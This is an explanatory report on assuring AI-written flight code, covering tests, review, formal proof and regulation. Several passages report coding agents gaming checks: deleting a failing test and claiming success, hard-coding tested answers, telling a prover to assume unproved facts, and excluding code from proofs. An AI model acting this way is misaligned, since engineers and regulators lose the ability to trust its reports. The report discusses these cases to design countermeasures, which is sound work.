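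Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so rates on a flight software project could be different. In everyday programming, serious cases seem to be less common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of those from Transluce's own work. One agent, told to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it couldn't get to work and then reported that it had converted the tests. A language model identified these cases using detailed rules, so the rates also depend on how well that model judged.

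Suppose an independent tester corrects the bottom row of the spoiler table, the test then fails, and an agent has to make it pass. The agent can correct the code, but it can also change the expected result back, delete the test, or write code that recognises the four tested combinations and returns the required answers. The UK AI Security Institute lists hard-coded answers to programming tasks among the known forms of cheating. After any of these changes, the agent can truthfully report that every test in the project passes.

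The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that an evaluation may not measure what people think it does if models can pass it in unintended ways. The same is true of a certification test. Engineers should therefore treat an agent's test report as a claim to be checked, whichever model produced it. The developer can:

- keep the approved tests where the agent can't edit them;
- have a separate system run them on the archived code;
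- compare the tests and expected results before and after the agent's work;
- hold back some tests that the agent never sees.

Aviation developers must already control their test files under configuration management, so most of this would be little extra work. The main addition is the hidden tests, which can expose code that special-cases the visible ones.

### Should people still review the code?

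In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human reviewers for most software changes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and a change can wait days for review. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all its tests at any hour, and try out a correction. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which concluded that everyday reviews seldom catch deep logic errors and are more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

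Monperrus is most persuasive about the arrangement many companies have chosen, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. The code looks tidy and the tests pass, so the reviewer approves it without much scrutiny. As agents get faster, the queue of changes grows and the reviews get worse. On flight software, poor reviews would undermine the full check that lets a developer use an unqualified model.

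But weak human review doesn't show that AI review is good enough. Monperrus offers no new experiment and relies partly on agents' success at fixing known problems in open-source Python projects. A reviewer of flight software has to find problems that nobody has reported, in code that may already pass its tests. Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree. But Monperrus also co-wrote the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, and its results are evidence that requiring agreement would help less than one might hope.

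The findings from Microsoft may not apply fully to aviation either. A DO-178C reviewer compares the code with a written requirement and records the result, which is closer to the formal inspections that IBM introduced in the 1970s than to a quick look at a colleague's changes. Monperrus argues for ending code review, but would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code, where a named person must be legally accountable. Flight software is both high-risk and regulated, so people would still have to approve it.

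Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman, are more sceptical of AI in certification. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) looked at a related but harder task than code review. An assurance argument explains why the evidence shows that a system is acceptably safe, and a reviewer has to find its weak points. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models to write or criticise such arguments, and eight of them tested how well this worked.

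Graydon and Lehman were not impressed by the tests and concluded that nobody had yet shown that the method works. Some researchers had quizzed models on the notation for safety arguments, but the answers are in manuals freely available online. Others had checked whether a model could reproduce parts of arguments that people had already written. In one study, a model had to find objections to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the objections on the researchers' list. But such examples were small, came from academic papers and may have been in the models' training data.

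Models have improved a great deal since the May 2025 survey, so it is weak evidence of what the best ones can do now. Its criticism of the tests is still valid, because a quiz about notation isn't evidence of sound judgement about safety, however well a model scores. Graydon and Lehman's concern about the people supervising models may matter even more as models improve. They point out that supervising a model's output is a different task from doing the work, and that researchers don't know how well people do it. An engineer who writes a safety argument has to think through every step, but may skip that thinking when given a polished draft, particularly if the model has been right many times before. Graydon and Lehman doubt that automating the typing would save much, since the thinking is the hard part.

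In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk prepared with Rushby, Bloomfield (2025) expects the burden of proof to shift. For now, engineers should have to justify using AI for this work, but in future they may have to justify *not* using it. That seems reasonable, since people's reviews are far from perfect and many of their mistakes overlap too. To know when the shift should happen, researchers would have to measure what people and models miss on the same flight code, which none of these experiments did.

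In the meantime, the most useful arrangement is probably to divide the work between people and AI. An engineer who has not seen the code works out the expected results from the requirement, an AI writes the test scripts, and a separate system runs them. The AI also reviews every change and may catch faults that the human reviewer misses, but its review earns no certification credit. To discourage careless approvals, the developer can occasionally put a known fault into a copy of the code, such as a spoiler line without its brackets, and see whether the human reviewer and the AI notice it. Over many trials, the developer would also learn how often both miss the same fault.

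## Can mathematical proof replace trust in the author?

A mathematical proof can show that the code meets its specification without requiring trust in the author. It can't show that the specification is right, that the sensors work or that the flight computer behaves as the proof assumes.

Formal verification is the use of proof on programs. The argument for using it on AI-written code is that an expert may need weeks to find a proof, but a small program can easily check that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Whether the code comes from a veteran engineer or from a model that is usually wrong, it meets its specification for every input the specification covers if the checker accepts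 the proof.

A proof would avoid two problems with other kinds of evidence. Nobody can test software for billions of hours, but a proof covers every input. A second model reviewing the code may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules and has no training data.

### Contracts and loop invariants

To prove anything about a function, engineers first have to state what it should do in a notation with an exact meaning, usually as a contract. The precondition must be true when another part of the program calls the function, and the postcondition must be true when the function finishes. A verification tool tries to prove the precondition at every call, then assumes it when trying to prove the postcondition. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) give the example of a procedure that replaces one character in a string, with the precondition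 that the position lies within the string. For a string of five characters, the tool proves the precondition for a call that changes position 2 and reports a problem with one that changes position 10.

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, restricted so that tools can analyze it. Frama-C similarly analyzes C programs, with contracts written in a notation called ACSL, and Dafny is a separate language with contracts built in. All three turn contracts into logical formulas and pass them to automatic solvers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

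Loops need an extra statement, the loop invariant, which must be true before and after every pass. Suppose the spoiler software accepts the weight signal only after it has been true for half a second, or 25 readings at intervals of 20 milliseconds. A loop checks the stored readings in turn and returns "no" as soon as it finds a false one. Its invariant is "every reading checked so far was true". This holds at the start, because no readings have been checked. If it holds before a pass and the loop continues, it still holds afterwards. So if the loop reaches the end, all 25 readings were true.

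Testing every combination of 25 readings would take 33,554,432 tests, while the proof is the same length for 25 readings or 25,000. An invariant that an AI suggests needs no review, because a false one makes the proof fail, but preconditions and postconditions do need review, because they define what is being proved.

### The spoilers that never deploy

The most obvious safety property for the spoilers is that they never deploy unless the system is armed and at least one ground signal is true. Here it is as an ACSL contract, above a function that meets it:

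```c
/*@ ensures \result ==> armed && (weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning); */
bool deploy(bool armed, bool weight_on_wheels, bool wheels_spinning)
{
    return false;
}
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, `\result` is the function's answer, and `==>` means "implies". The function's answer is always "no", so it never deploys the spoilers at the wrong time. A verification tool would prove it correct, even though it would leave the spoilers down after every landing.

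The contract needs a second clause, which requires the spoilers to deploy whenever the condition holds:

```c
/*@ ensures \result ==> armed && (weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning);
    ensures armed && (weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning) ==> \result; */
```

The function that always returns "no" now fails, and so does the line without its inner brackets. Any function that passes returns the required answer for all eight combinations of inputs.

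For this function, either clause is about as long as the code, so an engineer could check the code as easily as the contract. Proof is more useful when the specification is much simpler than the program. For example, "the elevator command never exceeds its limit" takes one line, but the code that calculates the command may take hundreds.

Preconditions can also hide a fault. Suppose an agent can't prove the line without brackets and adds the precondition `requires armed`. When the system is armed, the line gives the same answer with or without brackets, so the proof succeeds. The tool could still detect the fault by checking the code that calls the function, unless the agent has left that code out of the proof.

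In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) measured how common weak specifications are in 3,910 functions that Dafny had already verified. They call a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it but give different outputs for the same input. They found that 3,323 (85%) were weak. One function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. They replaced the calculation with the answer zero, and Dafny verified that too, although the original function gives 462 for one test ladder.

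The 85% comes from benchmark programs, so it is not an estimate for avionics. But experts have left similar gaps in serious systems. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, in which researchers disabled the code that prevents a request from being processed twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection.

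Software can find many weak specifications. DafnyCert first tries to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. If that fails, it makes small changes to the code and looks for a version that still verifies but behaves differently. It settled 91% of the 3,910 cases without help. This method wouldn't reveal a specification that is precise but wrong, such as one that always deploys the spoilers when the wheels are spinning.

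### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out how a developer can use proof as evidence. RTCA and EUROCAE published it with DO-178C in 2011, and its European name is ED-216. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also justify the assumptions behind each proof. None of these conditions depends on who wrote the code or the proof.

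| Usual evidence under DO-178C | Can proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Review of code against low-level requirements | Yes |
| Tests of single functions against low-level requirements | Yes, if the developer also shows that the compiled code keeps the proved properties |
| Coverage measures such as MC/DC | Yes, for the functions proved, but the developer must do other checks instead |
| Tests of the program on the target computer | No |
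| Judgement that the system requirements are right | No, because this lies outside DO-178C |

To replace coverage measurement, the developer must show that the proofs cover each requirement completely and that the requirements specify the output for every input. The one-clause spoiler contract would fail the second condition, because it doesn't specify what happens when the system is armed and the aircraft is on the ground. The developer must also show that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code.

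Tests on the target computer are still necessary because a proof about source code can't show, for instance, that the program reads the weight switch from the right input pin. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* points out that SPARK's contracts can also run as ordinary checks during testing. A test could then reveal that the compiled program breaks a contract that the source code meets.

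Airbus used proof in this way before DO-333 existed. For part of the critical C code on the A380, its engineers wrote each function's low-level requirements as a contract and proved that the code met it. They used Caveat, a tool from the French research agency CEA, which later helped develop Frama-C. This "unit proof" replaced unit tests, but Airbus still tested the assembled software on its target computer. This shows that proof can earn certification credit, although people wrote both the code and the contracts.

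### How well does AI write verified code?

AI has very quickly become better at proving software correct. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite an older benchmark, CLEVER, on which models solved about one of 161 problems that required verified code in Lean. In September 2026, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reported that agents had written 125,000 lines of Lean proof for cryptographic programs, at a cost of a few dollars per line of program code.

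Larger results followed that autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs rule out memory errors for any input up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used agents to write 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about software for the Signal messaging service (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). These proofs cover a small test program built on Signal's library, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes.

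At this scale, the difficulty of finding proofs is no longer a convincing reason to rule out formal verification of flight software. But these projects were easier to specify than flight software usually is. Published standards define cryptographic algorithms exactly, and "no memory errors" means much the same in every program, whereas the specification for a flight function usually starts as a sentence in English.

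Wei and colleagues built FORGE to verify AI-written Java for safety-critical systems. They tried it on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long.

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java from the requirements, using a restricted set of constructs.
2. FORGE translates the Java into formal models.
3. Dafny checks each change of mode against a contract. Two other tools, FDR4 and Isabelle, look for states in which the controller could get stuck.
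4. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt.

| Feedback given to Claude | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| None, with a single attempt | 0 of 30 |
| Errors from compiling and translating the code | 0 of 15 |
| Those errors and the results from the proof tools | 15 of 15, after two or three attempts |

The first row slightly understates how well single attempts did at verification, because 11 of the 30 programs didn't compile. The other two rows are strong evidence that feedback from the proof tools caused the improvement. The tools also found different faults. In the chemical detector, only Isabelle flagged a final state that couldn't respond to further events.

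FORGE's main weakness is that it generates the Dafny contracts from the Java code. If Claude had left the brackets out of a condition, the contract would probably contain the same mistake, and Dafny would prove only that the code matches a contract derived from it. FORGE also checks that every requirement has some corresponding code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't show whether the code implements the requirement correctly. An early version produced some contracts consisting only of the word "true", which any program satisfies. Wei and colleagues replaced these and added a check for empty contracts.

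*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) addresses a part of C contracts that models often get wrong, the frame condition, which states which memory a function may change and which areas must not overlap. In one example, a function adds the first two numbers in a list and stores the sum at an address the caller chooses. If the list contains 3 and 5, the result should be 8. But if the caller chooses the address of the second number, the function overwrites the 5 with a 3 before reading it, and the result is 6. An earlier AI tool had written a contract that allowed this call, and Frama-C reported a full proof.

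AutoFraming analyses the code to find which areas of memory must stay separate, then gives the model an outline of the contract that the model may not weaken. It produced error-free frame conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems, compared with about a third for the best earlier method. On 51 functions from academic examples, the rate rose from 80.4% to 96.1%.

These contracts are useful to engineers who want to reuse a function safely. But AutoFraming derives them from the code, so they describe what the function does, not what it should do. For the same reason, DO-178C doesn't let developers derive tests from the code.

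### SPARK and GNAT Foundry

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language with a long history in critical systems. SPARK's proof tool proved all 49,280 formulas generated from the code and its contracts. For one encryption scheme, Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, whereas a junior developer took about six weeks to do similar work by hand. This is only one comparison, but it suggests a large saving of time.

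Some of the code was still wrong. In one program, an agent swapped two items in the calculation of the encryption keys. All the proofs passed because no contract specified the correct order, but the program failed to exchange encrypted data with other software. An agent that couldn't prove part of another program told the tool to assume the missing facts and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded code from the proof in many places.

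AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, has built a product called GNAT Foundry on the same idea. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, describes the product as a combination of AI code generation, SPARK proof and requirements, and states that it "proves every line". This is the vendor's own account, and the strength of the claim depends on what the product proves about each line.

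At the level AdaCore calls Silver, the proof shows that a program has no run-time errors, such as a number too large for its variable. Such a proof would have required the Ariane 5 engineers to write down the speed limit that the guidance software relied on. But a function that never deploys the spoilers would also pass. Gold adds proofs of chosen properties of what the program does. In AdaCore's own trial on guidance software for a simulated Mars rover, an agent reached Silver without help and wrote the Gold contracts, but had mixed results in proving them. AI did better on encryption software, where AdaCore reports that an agent wrote and fully proved three standard algorithms without human guidance. That agent started from formal specifications by the US National Security Agency, so it did not have to work out for itself what the software should do.

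### What a proof still assumes

Even a valid proof about the right property depends on several other things. Some have good technical answers, while others need human judgement:

| Assumption | Technical answer | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is strong and correct | Tools that detect weak specifications | What the aircraft needs |
| The sensors and hardware work | Redundant sensors; tests with deliberate faults | Which failures the software must survive |
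| The answer arrives in time | Analysis of worst-case running time | How late is too late |
| Rounding does no harm | Proof tools that model rounding | How large an error is acceptable |
| The compiler translates correctly | A verified compiler, or proof of the machine code | Whether the description of the processor is accurate |
| The checker rejects false proofs | A small kernel, run in a clean environment | Which basic assumptions to allow |

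**Sensors and hardware.** The spoiler proof treats `weight_on_wheels` as a true-or-false value, with no connection to whether the aircraft is actually on the ground. If the switch sticks at true during the approach, the proved function raises the spoilers in flight. Proof could have exposed this design flaw, but only if a safety engineer had thought to add a requirement that no single false signal may deploy the spoilers. The function can't meet that requirement, so the proof would have failed.

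An ordinary contract doesn't limit how long a function takes to run. Separate tools can calculate an upper limit on the running time from the machine code and a model of the processor. This works well on simple processors but is harder on chips with several cores, where one program may have to wait while another uses the memory.

**Floating-point arithmetic.** Computers store most fractions and very large numbers only approximately. Suppose a flight timer counts milliseconds in a 32-bit floating-point number. After 16,777,216 milliseconds, or about 4.7 hours, adding one no longer changes the value, because the format can't represent the next whole number. A proof that used exact arithmetic would show the timer still running. Frama-C and SPARK can both account for the rounding a computer does, but this makes the proofs harder. Engineers also have to decide how much error the aircraft can tolerate.

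Most of these tools prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, and compilers have bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines cases in which a compiler bug could invalidate guarantees about a program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes one solution, CompCert, an optimising C compiler that its developers proved correct. That proof still depends on a specification, and Silva and colleagues mention that CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor once omitted a limit on the size of numbers inside instructions.

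The other answer is to prove the machine code directly, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that engineers then don't have to trust the compiler, and that the method works for code from any programming language. The proof still depends on a correct description of the processor. DO-178C's tests of the compiled program remain a useful check on both approaches.

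Kleppmann's argument fits proof assistants best, because their kernels are small. SPARK, Frama-C and Dafny depend on larger programs that translate the code into formulas, and on solvers that may have bugs. A developer who wanted certification credit for the results of these tools would have to qualify the tools, though less strictly than a code generator.

An agent could also interfere with the checker. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of AI on mathematical conjectures, guards against this by having the agent submit only the text of its proof. A separate computer environment with a clean copy of Lean then compiles the proof and checks it again, allowing only three basic assumptions. An aviation developer could do the same with little effort.

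### When the AI also writes the specification

If the AI writes the specification as well as the code, the proof loses most of its value as an independent check. A model that misread the spoiler requirement as needing only spinning wheels could write that rule into the contract, write code to match and produce a valid proof, but the spoilers would still rise during take-off. DafnyCert would classify the specification as strong because it determines the answer for every input.

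Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give examples of how models get specifications wrong. One model had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false statement.

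In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which benefits if customers believe specifications need experts. But the figures come from other researchers, and DafnyCert's results also show that specifications that look adequate are often weak.

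It would be a mistake for developers of flight software never to read the formal models, because nobody would then compare the specification with what the aircraft needs. Wei and colleagues present skipping them as an advantage of FORGE. It would save time, and few programmers can read such models easily. But it would be better for engineers to write or approve the contracts and assumptions, and for the AI to write the code, invariants and proofs. In the Signal project, the 6.5 million lines of proof rested on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. That is about 1/250 as much to check, but still a lot for people to read carefully.

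Engineers can also test a contract before anyone writes the code. For the spoilers, they would take ordinary situations, such as a take-off run with the system not armed, decide what the panels should do in each, and compare that with what the contract requires. The take-off case would reveal the misreading without an engineer having to read the code or the proof.

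## What would a regulator need to see before approving AI-written flight code?

A regulator would need everything that DO-178C requires for handwritten code, plus evidence on a few points that a human author normally handles without being asked. No authority has written rules for AI-written flight code. Nearly all of the authorities' work on AI concerns learned components that run on board, so a developer has to base the case for approval on DO-178C and a few general statements about AI.

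### The FAA's roadmap and what followed

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, is the main American document. Its primary purpose is to find ways of assuring AI that operates in flight. Its detailed plans are for "learned AI", meaning a model that stops changing before it enters service. The FAA expects such models to need new methods, because engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements as they can trace the line of spoiler code.

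Two passages of the FAA's roadmap do apply to AI-written code. In one, the FAA warns that AI output can be false and holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". In the other, it gives high priority to research on using language models for software development, testing and traceability. People make mistakes in this work too, and the FAA thinks models might eventually do it with more assurance than people working by hand.

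The FAA also planned to draft two policy papers by the end of 2024. In one, it would tell applicants to disclose any plan to use AI in their systems or in developing documents, and to discuss a path to certification early. The other would list considerations for AI "used in the development of airborne systems and equipment". Read literally, that title covers a model that writes code, but the FAA may have had only trained components in mind. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published either paper.

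The FAA's later work has the same focus. Its *Technical Discipline* page describes its chief adviser on AI as working on components based on machine learning. A June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, evaluates verification methods for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

For now, the FAA handles new questions project by project. It records each one in an issue paper, with the applicant's position and its own. A developer who wants a model to write Level A code should expect this process, and would be wise to start it before the model writes any code.

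### EASA's proposals

EASA's May 2023 roadmap sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the human user, from Level 0, where the AI processes information without interacting with the user directly, to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are unrelated to the software levels A to E. They don't cover AI-written spoiler code, because no AI is on board the aircraft.

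Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines AI as technology that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. The model that wrote the code clearly fits this definition. If EASA's rules apply to AI-written code, it will probably be because they treat the model as a development tool.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper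 on AI, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). These are again techniques and uses for AI-based systems.

EASA's work on tools is more relevant. Waller lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of the agency's 2024–2027 programme, and the conference agenda from EASA (2025) included a workshop on them. The clearest result so far is the September 2026 paper in which EASA proposed when a tool should need qualification.

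### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main product is a draft standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models that engineers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, and only up to Level C. Software without machine learning stays under DO-178C.

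Deciding when to raise the spoilers is a Level A function, so a developer could not use the new standard for a neural network that does it. The developer could, however, have a language model write the line of C and take that code through DO-178C at Level A today.

The committee has had trouble settling even this limited scope. The first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee planned to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

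| Work on AI | Status in late 2026 | Does its stated scope include AI-written code? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024; no sign of the two policy papers | Only through general statements on responsibility and research |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed; responses pending in September | No, it covers AI-based systems |
| EASA's work on AI tools | Under way until 2027 | Probably, through the model as a tool |
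| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | No, ordinary software stays under DO-178C |

### AI inside the authority

The FAA also uses AI in its own work, which is separate from approving code written by someone else's AI. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in November 2026 that the agency was exploring AI for work that includes certifying new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). A June 2025 presidential order already directs the agency to start using AI to help review drone waiver applications (Autonomy Global, *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*). The FAA also imagined in its roadmap that a single model might one day read everything about an aircraft and point out gaps in the safety reports.

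Such a model could help, since no engineer can remember the whole design of a modern airliner. But using one to read an application wouldn't mean that the FAA accepted AI-written code. And if the applicant and the authority used similar models, both might overlook the same fault.

Under a July 2026 policy, the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, plans to destroy the prompts and outputs of its own generative AI after seven days, though staff must file any official records elsewhere (DOT, 2026). A developer of flight software should keep its prompts much longer, because a fault may take years to appear.

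### A worked case for the spoilers at Level A

Under DO-178C, the developer submits plans and later a summary of how it met the objectives. The standard doesn't require an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But arranging the same evidence as an assurance case makes it easier to see what AI authorship adds.

Suppose a developer wants to use the AI-written spoiler function at Level A. The table labels an item "required" if DO-178C requires it, "proposed" if a named source recommends it, and "inference" if neither applies but the item follows from the known weaknesses of AI-written code.

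| Step | Evidence for the spoiler function | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans | The plans state that a model will write the function, and who will check it | Plans required; early disclosure of AI proposed by the FAA |
| 2. Requirements | Engineers approve what the function must do, including when a signal is false | Review required; approval by a person is an inference |
| 3. Records | Model version, settings, prompts and the files it read | Identifying the tool required; keeping prompts is an inference |
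| 4. Coding rules | A static analyser finds no unexplained violation | Required |
| 5. Code review | Someone who neither wrote the prompt nor accepted the draft compares the code with the requirements | Independence required; counting the prompter as an author is an inference |
| 6. Tests | An engineer who hasn't seen the code works out the expected results | Tests from requirements required; hiding the code is an inference |
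| 7. Coverage | The tests achieve statement, decision and MC/DC coverage | Required |
| 8. Proof | A tool proves both clauses of the contract | Proposed by AdaCore; optional under DO-178C |
| 9. Object code | Engineers verify any instructions that don't correspond to the source | Required |
| 10. Responsibility | A named engineer signs for the function and can explain it | Company's responsibility stated by the FAA; one name per function is an inference |

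The case for the current function fails at step 2 because one stuck weight switch can still raise the panels during the approach. The regulator should reject the design for that reason, before considering who wrote the code.

The safety engineers could fix this by adding a lock. A second computer, with its own radio altimeter to measure height above the ground, would let hydraulic pressure reach the panels only below ten feet. A stuck switch would then have no effect until the aircraft was almost on the runway. The engineers would have to study what happens in those last ten feet and if the altimeter fails, then add the lock to the system requirements. A model might suggest such a lock if someone asked, but an engineer still has to decide whether it is enough.

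For step 3, the prompts are more useful for investigating faults than for judging the code. If a tester finds that the model grouped the terms in "A and B or C" incorrectly, the developer can search the records for every other function the same model wrote from a similarly worded requirement. Without the records, someone would have to re-examine all the code.

At step 5, the reviewer should look for decisions as well as errors. The reviewer should check which requirement each constant, delay and default value comes from, and tell the safety engineers about any that don't come from one.

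Steps 6 and 7 are unusually easy here because the tester can run all eight combinations of inputs on the real flight computer, which also achieves MC/DC. The tester would add abnormal cases, such as a signal that the sensor marks as invalid. The requirements must specify the result in each case, so writing these tests may send the engineers back to step 2.

Once all eight tests have passed, proving the line correct adds little. A proof covering the function and the lock together would be more useful. Engineers could write down the property "no single false signal raises the panels above ten feet" and have a tool check it against a model of both computers and all their sensors. The original design would fail that check, and the design with the lock should pass if the two computers share no signal.

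At step 9, a C compiler will probably turn `&&` and `||` into a few conditional jumps, and an engineer can match each one to the source. This matching takes more work in other languages. An Ada compiler, for example, may insert checks that aren't in the source, such as whether an array index is within range.

Step 10 matters because an auditor can't question a model the way they can question an engineer. In its roadmap, the FAA insists on treating AI as a computer or an algorithm, not a person, because describing AI as a colleague blurs who is responsible. The named engineer doesn't need to have written the code, but should be able to explain why the function does or doesn't have a delay.

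A regulator who accepted all ten items would still have no measured failure rate. This hardly matters for one line of code with no memory, because the tests cover all of its logic and the remaining doubts concern the sensors, the timing and the lock. For a flight-control program of 50,000 lines, the case for approval would depend much more on steps 2 and 5, which require human judgement.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) offers a way to decide how much extra evidence to demand. It classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how independently the model works, how much harm its output could do, and how easily people can observe that output. A model that drafts the spoiler line works under close supervision, and anyone who reads C can inspect the result, but the possible harm is as severe as it can be. An agent that rewrites 300 files overnight has less supervision,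 and its output is harder to observe, even if each file is less critical. In that case, a regulator could reasonably ask for smaller changes or more reviewers.

### Level D and spacecraft

Most of the table doesn't apply to a Level D maintenance log. The developer doesn't have to apply coding rules, review the source code, measure coverage or examine the object code. The developer still needs plans, sound high-level requirements, tests of the finished program and version control, and must show that the log can't interfere with more critical software on the same computer. Keeping the prompts would still be easy and useful, but a regulator would have little reason to require it.

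Safety expectations are highest for scheduled passenger flights and lower for small drones, and the FAA suggests that Level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could cause loss of control. AI-written control code could therefore fly first on such drones, with far less evidence than an airliner needs. This fits the FAA's advice to gain experience with AI where the risk is low. That experience would show how well developers manage a coding model, but not that the code was fit for Level A.

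A NASA spaceplane project would keep nearly all the steps and add tests with corrupted memory, a simulation of the whole landing, and usually analysis by a separate organisation. NASA, as the customer, would accept the remaining risk instead of an aviation authority doing so. For a private flight, the launch licence would require evidence only if a spoiler failure could endanger the public.

### Can the aircraft's design make the case easier?

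The amount of evidence depends on what happens when the software fails, which designers can influence. The simplest method is partitioning, in which the operating system gives each program its own memory and fixed slots of processor time, so that a fault in one program can't overwrite another's data or delay it. The AI-written maintenance log can then share a computer with the spoiler function and remain at Level D. Without partitioning, the log would need Level A evidence too. The partitioning software itself must meet the level of the most critical program it protects.

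Partitioning doesn't protect a program from bad data that it reads from another program. If the spoiler function read its wheel-speed threshold from a file maintained by the logging program, an error in the logging program could still raise the spoiler panels.

**Dissimilar channels.** ARP4754, SAE's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows lower assurance levels when a catastrophe would require two independent parts to go wrong. One part can stay at Level A while the other drops as low as Level C, or both can be Level B. Unwanted spoiler deployment in flight would require errors in both the spoiler function and the lock, so the developer could propose Level B for each. That would remove the need for MC/DC and the extra checks on object code.

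The developer would have to show that the two parts are independent, and AI makes this harder. Boeing originally had three teams write separate versions of the 777's flight-control program. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing judged their independence lost and went back to a single version. Coding models are less likely to ask questions, but they tend to make the same mistakes. A regulator should therefore be slow to accept a spoiler function and a lock that two models wrote from the same document. It would be safer to have an AI write one and have people or a rule-based generator produce the other from requirements that a different engineer wrote.

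**Run-time assurance** can be used when a complex function is too hard to verify fully but engineers can describe simply what it must never do. A small monitor watches the function and hands control to a simple backup before the aircraft leaves a safe range. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this arrangement, separates the complex function, the monitor, the switch and the backup so that engineers can concentrate their effort on the last three. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with the pilot in place of the complex function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

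Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 how to put numbers on such a design. The rate at which the complex function does something dangerous and the monitor lets it through is at most

(rate of dangerous outputs) × (probability that the monitor is imperfect)

Rushby roughly estimates that a Level A program has a one in ten thousand chance of being imperfect. If that holds for the monitor, the complex function must go wrong less than once in 100,000 hours to reach one failure in a billion hours overall. By the 3/T rule, engineers could support that with 300,000 hours of failure-free running, which a hundred realistic simulators would complete in about four months. The weak points are the estimate for the monitor and the realism of the simulators. The calculation also leaves out the harm a monitor can do by intervening when it shouldn't.

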